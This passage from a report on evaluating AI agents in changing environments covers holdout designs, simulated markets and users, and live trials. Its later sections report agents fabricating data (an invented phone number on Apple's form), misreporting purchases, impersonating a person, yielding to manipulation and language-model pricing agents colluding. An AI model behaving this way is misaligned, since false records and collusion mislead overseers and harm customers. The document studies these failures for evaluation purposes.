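More testing helps less than it would in a stable environment. Increasing the number of tests from 100 to 10,000 a month shortens the best window to about 12 days and cuts the total error from 5.5 points to 1.2. The error falls by a factor of less than 5, whereas a hundred times the data would normally cut it by a factor of 10. The formula is also conservative, because under steady drift the average result in the window is only half as old as the oldest one. Allowing for this lengthens the best window at 100 tests a month from 1.8 months to 2.9.

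The formula doesn't fit sudden changes. If the site replaces its whole booking process on 1 March, results from February may not help predict results in April, so the window should begin on 1 March.

### Telling the agent's own effects from everything else

All these methods can show that something changed without showing whether the agent caused it. The company needs to know the cause because altering the agent could reverse a change it caused, but outside change will continue whatever the company does. Participants in the NIST workshops said the field doesn't think enough about feedback between people and AI systems.

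To identify a cause, the company needs some people who did not get the agent. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it to randomly chosen patients first, so it can compare them with patients who had the previous standard of care. The other let doctors use it wherever they liked, so it has no comparison group. A company that gives its booking agent to every customer on the first day has no comparison group either, and it can't create one later.

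Online companies have long experience with such groups. Facebook runs thousands of experiments on its users every day. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes how the company keeps a holdout group out of all of them to measure their combined long-term effect. In that paper, Collis and colleagues used the group as a nine-year experiment on advertising.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), a study from Google, examines how people's willingness to click on search ads changes with the ads they have seen. Showing more ads changes the number of clicks immediately, and it may also teach people over several months to ignore ads. Simply comparing two groups for months mixes the two effects. The immediate effect also changes with the seasons and with every update to the search engine, and the team found it basically impossible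 to correct for this with a statistical model.

To solve this problem, they showed both groups the same ads after one group had seen more ads for several months. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned. To track the learning as it happened, they added another group, made up of new people drawn at random each day, who saw the extra ads for only that day. On any given day, this group and the long-term group saw the same ads in the same season and differed only in their past exposure to the extra ads.

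Across ten changes to the ads, people's behaviour moved towards a new level along a curve much like the one assumed earlier for the restaurants. The learned effect was strong on phones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years, though a short experiment could easily have supported the opposite decision. The team says the cut was good for both users and the business.

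The booking company could copy this design by randomly assigning customers to receive the agent either now or in six months, then comparing the two groups on the day the second group starts. Both groups would face the same restaurants and website, so a difference between them would show how six months of use had changed the customers. Anthropic's comparison of long-standing and newer users did not use random assignment.

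This kind of experiment can't measure how restaurants respond to the agent. If restaurants demand deposits because of the agent, they will probably demand them from every customer, including those in the holdout group. Both groups are then affected equally, and the company mistakes a change the agent caused for an outside one. Hohnhold and colleagues similarly warn that their own method can't capture how advertisers react.

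### Treating different shares of different cities

Economists deal with this problem by varying how many people in each place receive the treatment. *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) studied a French programme that gave young, educated job seekers extra help in finding work. Critics suspect that such programmes only help some people get jobs that others would otherwise have got. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose who would be offered it within each market.

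After eight months, job seekers who were offered help were significantly more likely to have found a stable job than those in the same programme who were not. But when many people in a market get help, those without it may be worse off as a result, which makes the help look better than it is. The markets at 0%, where nobody was offered help, provide a comparison without this distortion. Using that comparison, Crépon and colleagues found that the gains came partly at the expense of people without help, particularly where jobs were scarce. The gains also faded with time, and the programme seems to have had very little net benefit.

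These invented figures show how the design might look for the booking agent. Before release, diners in every city get 83% of the tables they ask for. The results a year later are as follows.

| Share of diners offered the agent | Success with the agent | Success without it | City average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 90% | 78% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 74% | 80% |
| 75% | 81% | 69% | 78% |
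| 100% | 76% | | 76% |

In every city where only some diners have the agent, those with it do 12 points better than those without. Evaluators running an ordinary experiment in any one of these cities would have judged the agent a success. But diners do worse in cities where everyone has the agent than in cities where nobody has it. The design also separates change caused by the agent from outside change. Success fell by 3 points in cities without the agent, which is the outside change, and by 7 points in cities where everyone had it, so the agent accounts for the other 4 points.

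The calculation assumes that the agent's effects stay inside each city. If a national restaurant chain reacts to the agent by requiring deposits everywhere, the cities at 0% will get them too, and the company will count them as outside change. Crépon and colleagues raised a similar concern when they presented their early results. Job seekers may compete with people far outside the group in the study, and an effect spread over so many people would be real but too diluted to detect.

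Such an experiment is also hard to do well. The experimenter compares cities, so a million diners in six cities provide much less information than one might expect from so large a sample. The company also has to keep its product out of some cities for a year, which few companies will want to do. A staggered release is an easier compromise if the company chooses the order of the cities at random, but it leaves no untreated cities for comparison just as the slower responses begin to appear.

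### Failures too rare to count

A steady success rate doesn't show that an agent is still safe. The booking agent could fail 2% of the time every month while its typical failure changes from booking the wrong time to charging the wrong card. Accuracy can even rise as harm grows, as in the earlier example of the hospital that rationed treatment. Companies therefore have to count serious failures separately, and these are often very rare.

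Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and the company wants to know if the rate doubles. It compares two periods, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The standard formula gives the number of conversations it needs in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.00001 and p₂ = 0.00002, n is about 2.4 million conversations per period. The company would expect around 24 cases in one period and 47 in the other. Each period would need nearly twice as many conversations as OpenAI's whole study of its forecasts.

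Grader errors make a change in the rate much harder to detect. If an automatic grader also wrongly flags 10 harmless conversations in every 100,000, the company has to distinguish 11 flags per 100,000 from 12, which takes about 18 million conversations in each period. Checking every flagged conversation by hand would remove most of these errors, but it would mean reading a few hundred harmless conversations in a sample of 2.4 million.

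Large increases are far easier to find. Detecting a rise from 1 to 10 per 100,000 takes only about 110,000 conversations in each period. But a booking company with 10,000 bookings a month would need almost a year for each period to detect that rise, and nearly 20 years to detect a doubling.

A small company can count near misses, which are more common than failures. For the booking agent, these might be duplicate payments that the bank refused. If there are 50 near misses for every real double charge, the company needs about a fiftieth of the data, or roughly five months instead of 20 years. This works only while the ratio stays at 50 to 1. If the bank relaxes its checks, near misses will fall as double charges rise, so the count will wrongly indicate that failures are becoming rarer.

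## How can an evaluation include people and systems that adapt?

Monitoring can reveal that restaurants have begun to demand deposits, but only after customers have started paying them. To learn about such reactions before release, evaluators have to put the people and systems that might react into the test.

Trivedi and colleagues define the difference formally. An evaluation has a distribution of interactions, D, and a scoring rule, μ. In a static evaluation, D is the same whichever policy π takes the test. In a dynamic evaluation, it becomes D_π, because the agent's counterparties (the people, organisations and AI systems that deal with it) change their own policies in response to it:

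static score = μ(π; D)

dynamic score = μ(π; D_π)

In a dynamic test of the booking agent, the share of simulated restaurants that demand deposits would depend on how often the agent had cancelled. A test with 10,000 varied restaurants would still be static if the same third demanded deposits from every agent.

The boundary between fixed and adaptive environments is less sharp than the formulas suggest. A simulated caller gives different answers to different agents, but it adapts only if its way of responding also changes. A restaurant program that demands deposits once cancellations pass 10% never changes its code, but over several months it behaves like a manager who has learned from experience. In practice, evaluators can check whether an agent's behaviour in early rounds alters the conditions it meets in later ones.

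### Four choices behind a dynamic score

Trivedi and colleagues set four requirements for a valid dynamic evaluation and find that no existing approach meets them all.

Counterparties have to adapt strategically, not at random. For the restaurants, evaluators must choose which responses are possible (requiring deposits, shortening holding times, or blocking the agent), how a restaurant picks one after seeing its results, and what evidence about real restaurants supports these choices.

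Evaluators also have to decide how many levels of mutual modelling to allow, because the result may depend on the number they choose. For example, a simple restaurant reacts to last month's cancellations, while a more sophisticated one expects the agent to avoid restaurants that require deposits and sets its terms accordingly.

A dynamic score also depends on which equilibrium the group is approaching. In the earlier example, diners could settle into booking one table each or into hoarding tables. Evaluators learn little about one pattern from a test that starts near the other, so they have to specify which one they are measuring.

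Finally, scores must be comparable across runs, systems and groups of counterparties. If an agent does well in a single run with one set of simulated restaurants, evaluators can't tell whether the agent was good or the restaurants were lenient.

### Five ways to build one

Trivedi and colleagues list five kinds of method, each with a different doubt about its realism:

- Multi-actor sandboxes place the system among simulated actors whose policies change along with its own. The simulated population may not respond as a real one would.
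- Repeated studies with people bring the same participants back over several sessions. The participants and the intervals between sessions may not match those of real use.
- Adaptive red-teaming uses attackers that learn from each attempt, though they may not resemble the attackers a deployed system attracts.
- Reflexive-signal evaluations use outcomes that depend on the system's own output, such as prices in a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The traders and their incentives may differ from those around the deployed system.
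- Off-policy estimates reweight records of an old system to predict the results of a new one. The old records may not describe the conditions that the new system will meet.

The last method takes the least effort because it needs no new interactions. Suppose the old booking agent asked for a table at 7:30 half the time and at 6:00 the other half, while the new one would ask for 7:30 nine times in ten. The company counts each old 7:30 request 1.8 times and each 6:00 request 0.2 times, then recalculates the success rate. This works if restaurants treat a 7:30 request the same way whichever agent sends it. If they respond to the extra 7:30 requests by charging more for that hour, the old records won't show it. Trivedi and colleagues describe extending the method to strategic counterparties as an open problem.

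Most of the detailed designs so far are multi-actor sandboxes, or come close to being one.

### An environment with its own clock

In an ordinary sandbox, nothing happens while the model generates text. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that imitates a smartphone with 12 applications and 101 tools, keeps its clock running during that time. In one task, the agent asks the user's colleagues who is ordering a cab, and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. In another, a friend may reply suggesting a different time for a property viewing, and the agent has to update the calendar.

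GPT-5 at high reasoning effort completed none of the timed tasks with the clock running, but 34.4% when Froger and colleagues stopped it while the model was thinking. The same change raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score from 8.1% to 26.7%. Raising GPT-5's effort from minimal to high increased its score on ordinary multi-step tasks from 31.9% to 69.2% but lowered its score on timed tasks from 5.2% to zero. A sandbox with a stopped clock would have favoured high effort, the worse setting for urgent work.

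The size of the effect may be quite different now, because these models are old. In June 2026, the newest entries on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still dated from September 2025.

Most of Gaia2 is static by the formal definition. People wrote the events in advance, and the friend suggests another time regardless of how the agent has treated her. *ARE* (2025), which describes Gaia2's underlying software, explains that Gaia2 runs each scenario independently and treats other agents as part of the environment, not as equal participants. The benchmark therefore tests how an agent copes with outside change over minutes, but it includes no induced change that builds up over months.

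One version replaces applications with other language models, which the main agent has to instruct by message. When each model worked with copies of itself, Llama 4 Maverick completed 8.5% of these tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 29.3%. Teams with one as the main agent and the other running the applications completed between 16% and 18%. The same main agent can do about twice as well with better partners, so a score from this kind of test is hard to interpret without a description of the partners.

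### Unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot is a set of multiplayer games that tests how AI agents cope with players they have never met, usually mixed with players they know (*Melting Pot 2.0*, 2022). It separates a game's rules and physical world, called the substrate, from the background population of other players. The agents already know the substrate. By contrast, the experiments with altered command lines and websites changed the software and included no other players.

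The original version, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), had about 85 scenarios. Its designers trained the background players with reinforcement learning instead of writing each one by hand. These players react during a game but don't learn from the agent under test, so every agent faces the same opposition. The designers also proposed adding newer and better players over time. That would keep the test demanding, but scores from before and after an update would not be directly comparable.

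Concordia applies a similar protocol to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents. The agents talked and bargained in five kinds of situation, such as haggling over fruit, agreeing on a pub and organising a strike. Another language model, the game master, decided what happened. The organisers gave background players set strategies, including stubbornness, naive generosity and cooperation only with those who cooperate. The best agents also played against each other.

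Each scenario ran in one of two modes. In visitor mode, the agent under test is in the minority and has to fit in with the habits of the background players. In resident mode, copies of the agent form the majority and have to cope with a few outsiders. For a booking agent, visitor mode resembles the first weeks after release, and resident mode resembles a city where most diners have it. An agent could pass in visitor mode and fail in resident mode, as in the hoarding example, where trouble began only somewhere between 10% and 35% adoption.

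The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of five requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuading others, following conventions, negotiating, coordinating and discouraging antisocial behaviour. Every agent ran on Gemma 2, a small model from 2024, so the scores are poor evidence about current systems.

Several participants told the organisers that their agents had scored markedly higher on the public practice scenarios than on the hidden ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overfitted to the practice scenarios. A fixed population of counterparties makes scores comparable, but developers can learn how those counterparties behave, so evaluators need to keep at least part of the population secret.

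### Markets run by language models

The counterparties change their behaviour much more in simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two language models set prices for competing firms. In each period, each model received past prices and its own sales, chose a price and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't suggest cooperating with the rival or reveal that the rival was a computer. The two models could communicate only through prices.

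Prices quickly rose above the competitive level and stayed there. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the instructions changed how far prices rose. In a later version of the paper, the result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than those in the first experiments.

To test whether a model's notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned a sandboxed simulation to an earlier moment, replaced one model's notes with notes that advised avoiding a price war, and let the simulation continue. The new prices were substantially higher. Nobody can rewind a real market like this, so a simulation can sometimes explain a reaction better than field data can, even if it predicts the size of the reaction less accurately.

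Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the experiment to four firms and mixed the models. Lee ran 11 combinations of four models 20 times each, for 200 periods. The measure of collusion is

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so 0 means the firms earn what they would in ordinary competition and 1 means they earn as much as a monopoly. Markets with four copies of Claude reached 0.79, Gemini 0.72 and DeepSeek 0.24. GPT markets captured none of the extra profit, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled. (Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so these are not verdicts on the companies' best systems.)

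Lee's figures also show how a static test can lead to a bad decision. When all four firms charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per period. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, so the cut would look profitable in a test where rivals' prices are fixed. If the rivals respond and every firm's profit falls to the competitive level of 0.08, two periods of price war cost the firm more than it gained from the cut. But rivals don't always respond. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five, and in mixed markets the models that priced a few cents below it earned more than it did.

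Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion, but it made the results depend on which models were present. Two GPT firms out of four were enough to stop any market from settling into a stable pattern. The score for such a market therefore depends on which periods the evaluator averages.

The models in these markets adapt through their notes and a record of recent prices, while their weights stay fixed. The customers don't adapt. In Lee's market, a formula turns the four prices into sales, so no customer gets fed up and stops buying. Regulators are usually missing too, although Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that included one. Instructing the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the firms sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. They divided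 the market, and according to Lee, each withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply.

None of these simulations shows how soon a real market would react. The models reached high prices within a few dozen periods, but a period could stand for an hour or three months. Margins at the German petrol stations took about a year to rise. Evaluators can use a simulation to see which way prices might move, but they need field data to estimate when.

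### Do simulated users behave like people?

People are harder to simulate accurately than firms, because a firm's aim, at least, is easy to write down. The clearest test of simulated people so far comes from medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home and has to decide what to do, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others listed the relevant medical conditions.

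Bean and colleagues first gave the scenarios directly to three language models. Then they recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to work with one of the models or to use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine. Finally, they replaced the people with a language model instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
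|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right course of action about as often as those without one, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out necessary information, and only seven of these people added symptoms later. Many people who received a correct suggestion among several wrong ones then left it out of their answer. This second drop was larger than the first, and a test that scores only what the model writes would miss it.

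The simulated patients also didn't find the same scenarios difficult as real people did. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people's choices varied. Their scores for naming conditions had no detectable relationship to the human scores. With only ten simulated conversations per combination, chance may have hidden a weak relationship, but a strong one would probably have appeared.

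Bean and colleagues collected the human data in 2024, with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice. Participants were also imagining an illness, which may have made them less careful than people who are actually ill.

### Customers who are too helpful

Two studies from 2026 made similar comparisons with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark in which a language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

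The models that simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They gave names, order numbers and dates upfront, while a real customer might start by asking for help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. More capable models did not necessarily simulate customers more realistically.

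Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator act more like real people by including descriptions of human behavior in its instructions. Some of its behaviors became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. The trial used only 50 tasks, so better instructions may still work.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the choice of simulator alone can change a result. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a larger difference than developers often report between two versions of an agent.

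They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes, from zero to five, in five simulated runs. On the tasks that had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with Americans 30.8% of the time. Some of that gap is probably chance, because a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time. On the tasks that had succeeded in three of the five runs, the agent succeeded with Americans 39.0% of the time. The averages across all 18 tasks were much closer, at 50% in simulation (because of how the tasks were chosen) and 45.2% with Americans. A simulation can therefore give a roughly accurate overall score but badly wrong results for particular tasks.

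The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 33.4% and 52.1%, though the 33.4% comes from only 22 people. If speakers of African American Vernacular English became a larger share of an agent's customers, the agent's success rate would fall even if no individual changed.

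Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same. This seems sensible, provided the people resemble the agent's actual customers.

### Bringing the same people back

All three studies tested people when they first used the system. Bean's participants did at most two scenarios and Seshadri's did four tasks, all in one sitting. Participants had no time to become careless, learn shortcuts or lose a skill, the changes that could make a test result out of date.

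In a repeated study, people would use the booking agent in, say, six sessions over several months. Researchers should also recruit a new group for each session and compare it with the returning participants, as Google did each day in its study of search ads.

Evaluators might be able to observe some of this adaptation in less time. Users of Claude Code relaxed their supervision as they completed more sessions, so a participant who books twenty tables in a fortnight may develop habits that otherwise take a year. More frequent sessions wouldn't speed up the loss of skills through disuse, which takes time without practice.

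Dropout is the main statistical danger. Suppose 300 people start. Half succeed with the agent 90% of the time and half 60%, so the average is 75%. If 10% leave after each session, 177 remain for the sixth. If everyone who left came from the less successful half, the average rises to 85%, although nobody has improved. Evaluators should therefore compare the people who stayed with their own first-session results, and treat dropout as an outcome.

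### A protocol for the booking agent

A dynamic test of the booking agent could combine these designs:

1. The evaluators simulate a town with 200 restaurants and 2,000 diners. Some diners use older booking agents and others book for themselves.
2. They give the new agent to 10% of diners in some runs and 35% in others.
3. Each round represents a month. At the end of it, every restaurant sees its bookings, cancellations and empty tables, and may introduce a deposit, shorten its holding time, release more tables or do nothing.
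4. The test lasts 12 rounds, and the evaluators report the results of each one.
5. They repeat everything with the restaurants' rules frozen, to separate the effect of adaptation from everything else.

Every agent tested meets the same comparison population of restaurants, diners and rival agents. The members of this population begin in the same state and update in the same way for each test, but they may not behave identically throughout. The evaluators should build the population from models whose weights they can store, so that the models remain available. Seshadri and colleagues considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench paper, but Anthropic had retired it. When the population becomes outdated, the evaluators can run several agents against both the old and the new one to link later scores to earlier ones.

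Because the 2,000 diners in a town affect one another, each run counts as one observation, no matter how many bookings it contains. If success in the last round typically varies by 4 percentage points between runs, the average of 20 runs is accurate to within about 2 points.

Suppose the company is choosing between two agents. A cautious agent makes one booking per dinner and succeeds 88% of the time. A second agent books several tables and cancels the spare ones, which raises its success rate to 94% at restaurants without deposits, but it succeeds only 60% of the time at restaurants that require them. Restaurants introduce deposits only in response to the spare bookings, and after each round a fixed share of the restaurants without deposits introduces them. With these invented figures, the results by round are as follows.

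| Round | Cautious agent | Spare bookings, rules frozen | 3% of restaurants respond per round | 10% respond | 25% respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 88% | 94% | 92% | 87.5% | 79% |
| 6 | 88% | 94% | 89% | 80% | 68% |
| 12 | 88% | 94% | 84% | 71% | 61% |

An average over the year would hide when the ranking reverses, which is the most useful information. The cautious agent moves ahead in round 8 if restaurants respond slowly, in round 3 if they respond at the middle speed, and in round 2 if they respond quickly.

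The company could check the simulated restaurants by showing real managers the same monthly records and asking what they would do. Managers may not act as they predict, but if none of them say they would ever demand a deposit, the last two columns become much less plausible.

### Is a doubtful model of restaurants better than none?

The main objection to such a test is that it replaces one untested assumption with several. A frozen sandbox assumes that restaurants won't react. The dynamic version assumes a list of possible reactions, a rule for choosing among them, a speed, a starting population and a limit on how far ahead the restaurants plan. Any of these can be wrong, and a developer can search for a combination that gives a good score. Seshadri and colleagues moved a result by 9 points just by changing the simulated customer.

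Leaving restaurants out of an evaluation means assuming that they don't respond at all. This is the usual argument for simulating them, but it doesn't show that a simulation would be more accurate, because assuming no response is sometimes a good guess. OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT conversations did not beat a forecast that assumed no change from the previous model's rates.

Evaluators can measure whether a simulated counterparty is better than none, and Bean's experiment allows a rough comparison. For naming conditions, testing the models alone overestimated the average human result by at least 60 percentage points. With simulated patients, the error was at least 26 points. For choosing a course of action, simulated patients made the estimate of the average slightly worse. They were also of little use in predicting which scenarios people would find hard.

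On this evidence, there is no reason to trust a single dynamic score more than a static one. A range of simulated responses is more useful because it can show how strong a reaction would have to be to change a decision. In the booking example, the agent with spare bookings loses its lead once about 18% of restaurants demand deposits, since (94 − 88) ÷ (94 − 60) ≈ 0.18. That threshold depends on the agent's success rates with and without deposits, which the company can measure in an ordinary sandbox, but not on how quickly or why restaurants respond. After release, the company can count how many restaurants demand deposits.

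## What do tests in live settings add, and what do they give up?

A simulated town contains only the reactions that its builders thought of. Evaluators can instead send an agent into the real setting, with real websites, money and customers, and watch what happens. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call this an open-world evaluation: a long, messy, real task that evaluators judge by closely reading a few runs. They classify evaluations along five dimensions:

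- Openness: does the agent work among live users, services or platforms?
- Complexity and duration: would the task take a person days or weeks, with many steps that depend on one another?
- Number of tasks: are there few enough for close inspection?
- Human intervention: may people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA?
- Method: do evaluators rely mainly on logs, the records of what the agent did, or on one overall score?

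No single feature determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. Kapoor and colleagues include a project in which Claude agents built a C compiler in a sandbox. Some benefits of open-world evaluation therefore come from long tasks and careful reading of logs, which are also possible in a sandbox. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends reading the logs in any agent evaluation, because a score alone can't confirm that an agent is useful or safe in practice. But only a test in a live setting exposes the agent to the deployment environment as it is now.

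### An app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues run their evaluations under the name CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The team was less interested in the programming than in the surrounding bureaucracy, such as certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness.

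In about 45 minutes, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four of these steps were needed because of Apple's security rules, the team's approval before release, or a harness crash. The fifth was avoidable and happened because the agent lost track of login details it had received earlier.

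The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had replied. During the wait, the agent handed these checks to helper agents and shortened its notes without being told to, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. Most of the total cost would not have appeared in a sandbox that replied instantly.

The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the login details. Apple approved the app anyway, so the outcome alone would not have revealed this failure. Apple also accepted a sound switch that does nothing and a badly formatted screenshot. Its reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the run did not test how the agent would handle a rejection. In a sandbox, the evaluators could have rejected the app on purpose.

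### One business, simulated and real

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, simulated a vending business before it helped to run a real one. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simulation. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and orders stock from wholesalers by email. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula simulates the customers by calculating daily sales from prices, the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety on offer.

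Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In its shortest run, Sonnet tried to stock goods before they had arrived, declared the business closed, and then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the $2 fee.

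In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and a checkout tablet. Staff could message the agent, which Anthropic named Claudius, to request products. The customers were real, but the suppliers were partly simulated, because Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling the agent. The shop lost money. A second phase used newer models, and the table covers both phases.

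| Failure | Simulation | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on events that never happened | Tried to stock goods before delivery | Invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs |
| Raising false alarms | Tried to contact the FBI | Claimed to be a person in a blue blazer, then emailed company security |
| Giving in to pressure | Customers could not ask for anything | Handed out discounts and free goods |
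| Accepting false claims | Customers could not make any | Announced an employee as chief executive after a colleague's unsupported claim about a vote |
| Agreeing to an illegal deal | Customers could not propose one | Prepared to sign a contract for onions that a 1958 US law bans |

Someone who had read the simulation's logs could have expected the invented events and the false alarms. The other failures needed customers who could talk, so more runs of the same simulation would never have revealed them. (The simulation and the shop also used different models and tools, which may explain some of the contrast.)

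Real people can correct an agent's mistakes as well as mislead it. When a staff member pointed out the onion law, the agents cancelled the contract. In the simulation nobody corrected such mistakes, and on average every model eventually stopped selling anything. Customers who keep sending requests may make an agent less likely to stop.

### Why the second phase went better

Weeks at a loss became rare as the second phase went on. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had software for tracking customers, could see what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acted as chief executive, and new machines opened in New York and London. The customers' behavior had changed too, because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

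Any of these changes could account for part of the improvement. To separate their effects, evaluators would need to run the old and new versions in both the old and new environments, but they cannot recreate the conditions of early 2025, when customers had never dealt with Claudius. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes and doubts that the chief executive helped, since discounts fell by about 80% but refunds tripled. These judgements are reasonable, but the experiment could not measure the effect of each change.

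When Anthropic's staff grew bored of tricking the agent, the company took the shop to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Kapoor and colleagues, journalists there manipulated the agent into giving away goods. The agent may therefore have seemed robust in the office partly because staff had lost interest in tricking it.

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop whose AI manager hired two workers, and a Swedish café that passed a labour inspection. Company co-founder Lukas Petersson told *Fortune* that humans probably couldn't run the vending machine much better, but the article gives no figures.

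A trial with about 25 journalists at *Fortune* went less smoothly. The agent had to buy supplies for a conference. It rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but it lost track of several orders among dozens of simultaneous requests and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event. The false records resemble the mistaken deliveries in *Vending-Bench*, where the agent didn't have to handle requests from many customers at once.

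### Questions that work only once

The second CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power. The agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and a different harness had similar problems.

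Twelve members of the team made predictions beforehand. Nine of the 11 who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors they couldn't resolve, which didn't happen. Specialists can misjudge such basic points, which is a good reason to run the test.

The questions had to come from unpublished papers so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One of the papers is now public, so the test is no longer valid for later models. The team can use new papers, but then a higher score might only mean that the questions were easier. Kapoor and colleagues see the same difficulty in any test that uses the internet, because the information available to an agent grows and results from a year later aren't comparable. Testing on the live web therefore means giving up a fixed measure of progress.

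The CRUX team planned a new evaluation every month or two, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), but the team seems to have published only these two. Developers have released newer models than the two in the second study, so its scores are poor evidence about current agents.

### What a few runs can establish

One success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how often it will. An agent with a true success rate of 5% still has a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding on a single attempt, so one success rules out only rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that an agent gets its app published at least 90% of the time, evaluators would need 29 successes in a row, which would cost about $29,000 if each run cost as much as the first.

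Those runs would not be independent either, because Apple would probably notice a stream of near-identical breathing apps and treat the last one differently from the first. Repeating a live test can change the environment being tested and burden other people. Kapoor and colleagues stopped their two practice runs before submission to spare Apple's reviewers the extra work.

A single failure can be more informative. One invented phone number proves that the agent sometimes makes up data, and its developer can act on that without knowing how often it happens.

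Small samples make rankings of agents especially unreliable. In *Vending-Bench*, each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, but it increased its starting worth in only three runs, while OpenAI's o3-mini did so in four. If evaluators had picked one run of each at random, there was a 2/5 × 4/5 = 32% chance that Sonnet had failed to grow its business and o3-mini had succeeded. A single trial of each would thus have put the model with the lower average ahead at least about a third of the time.

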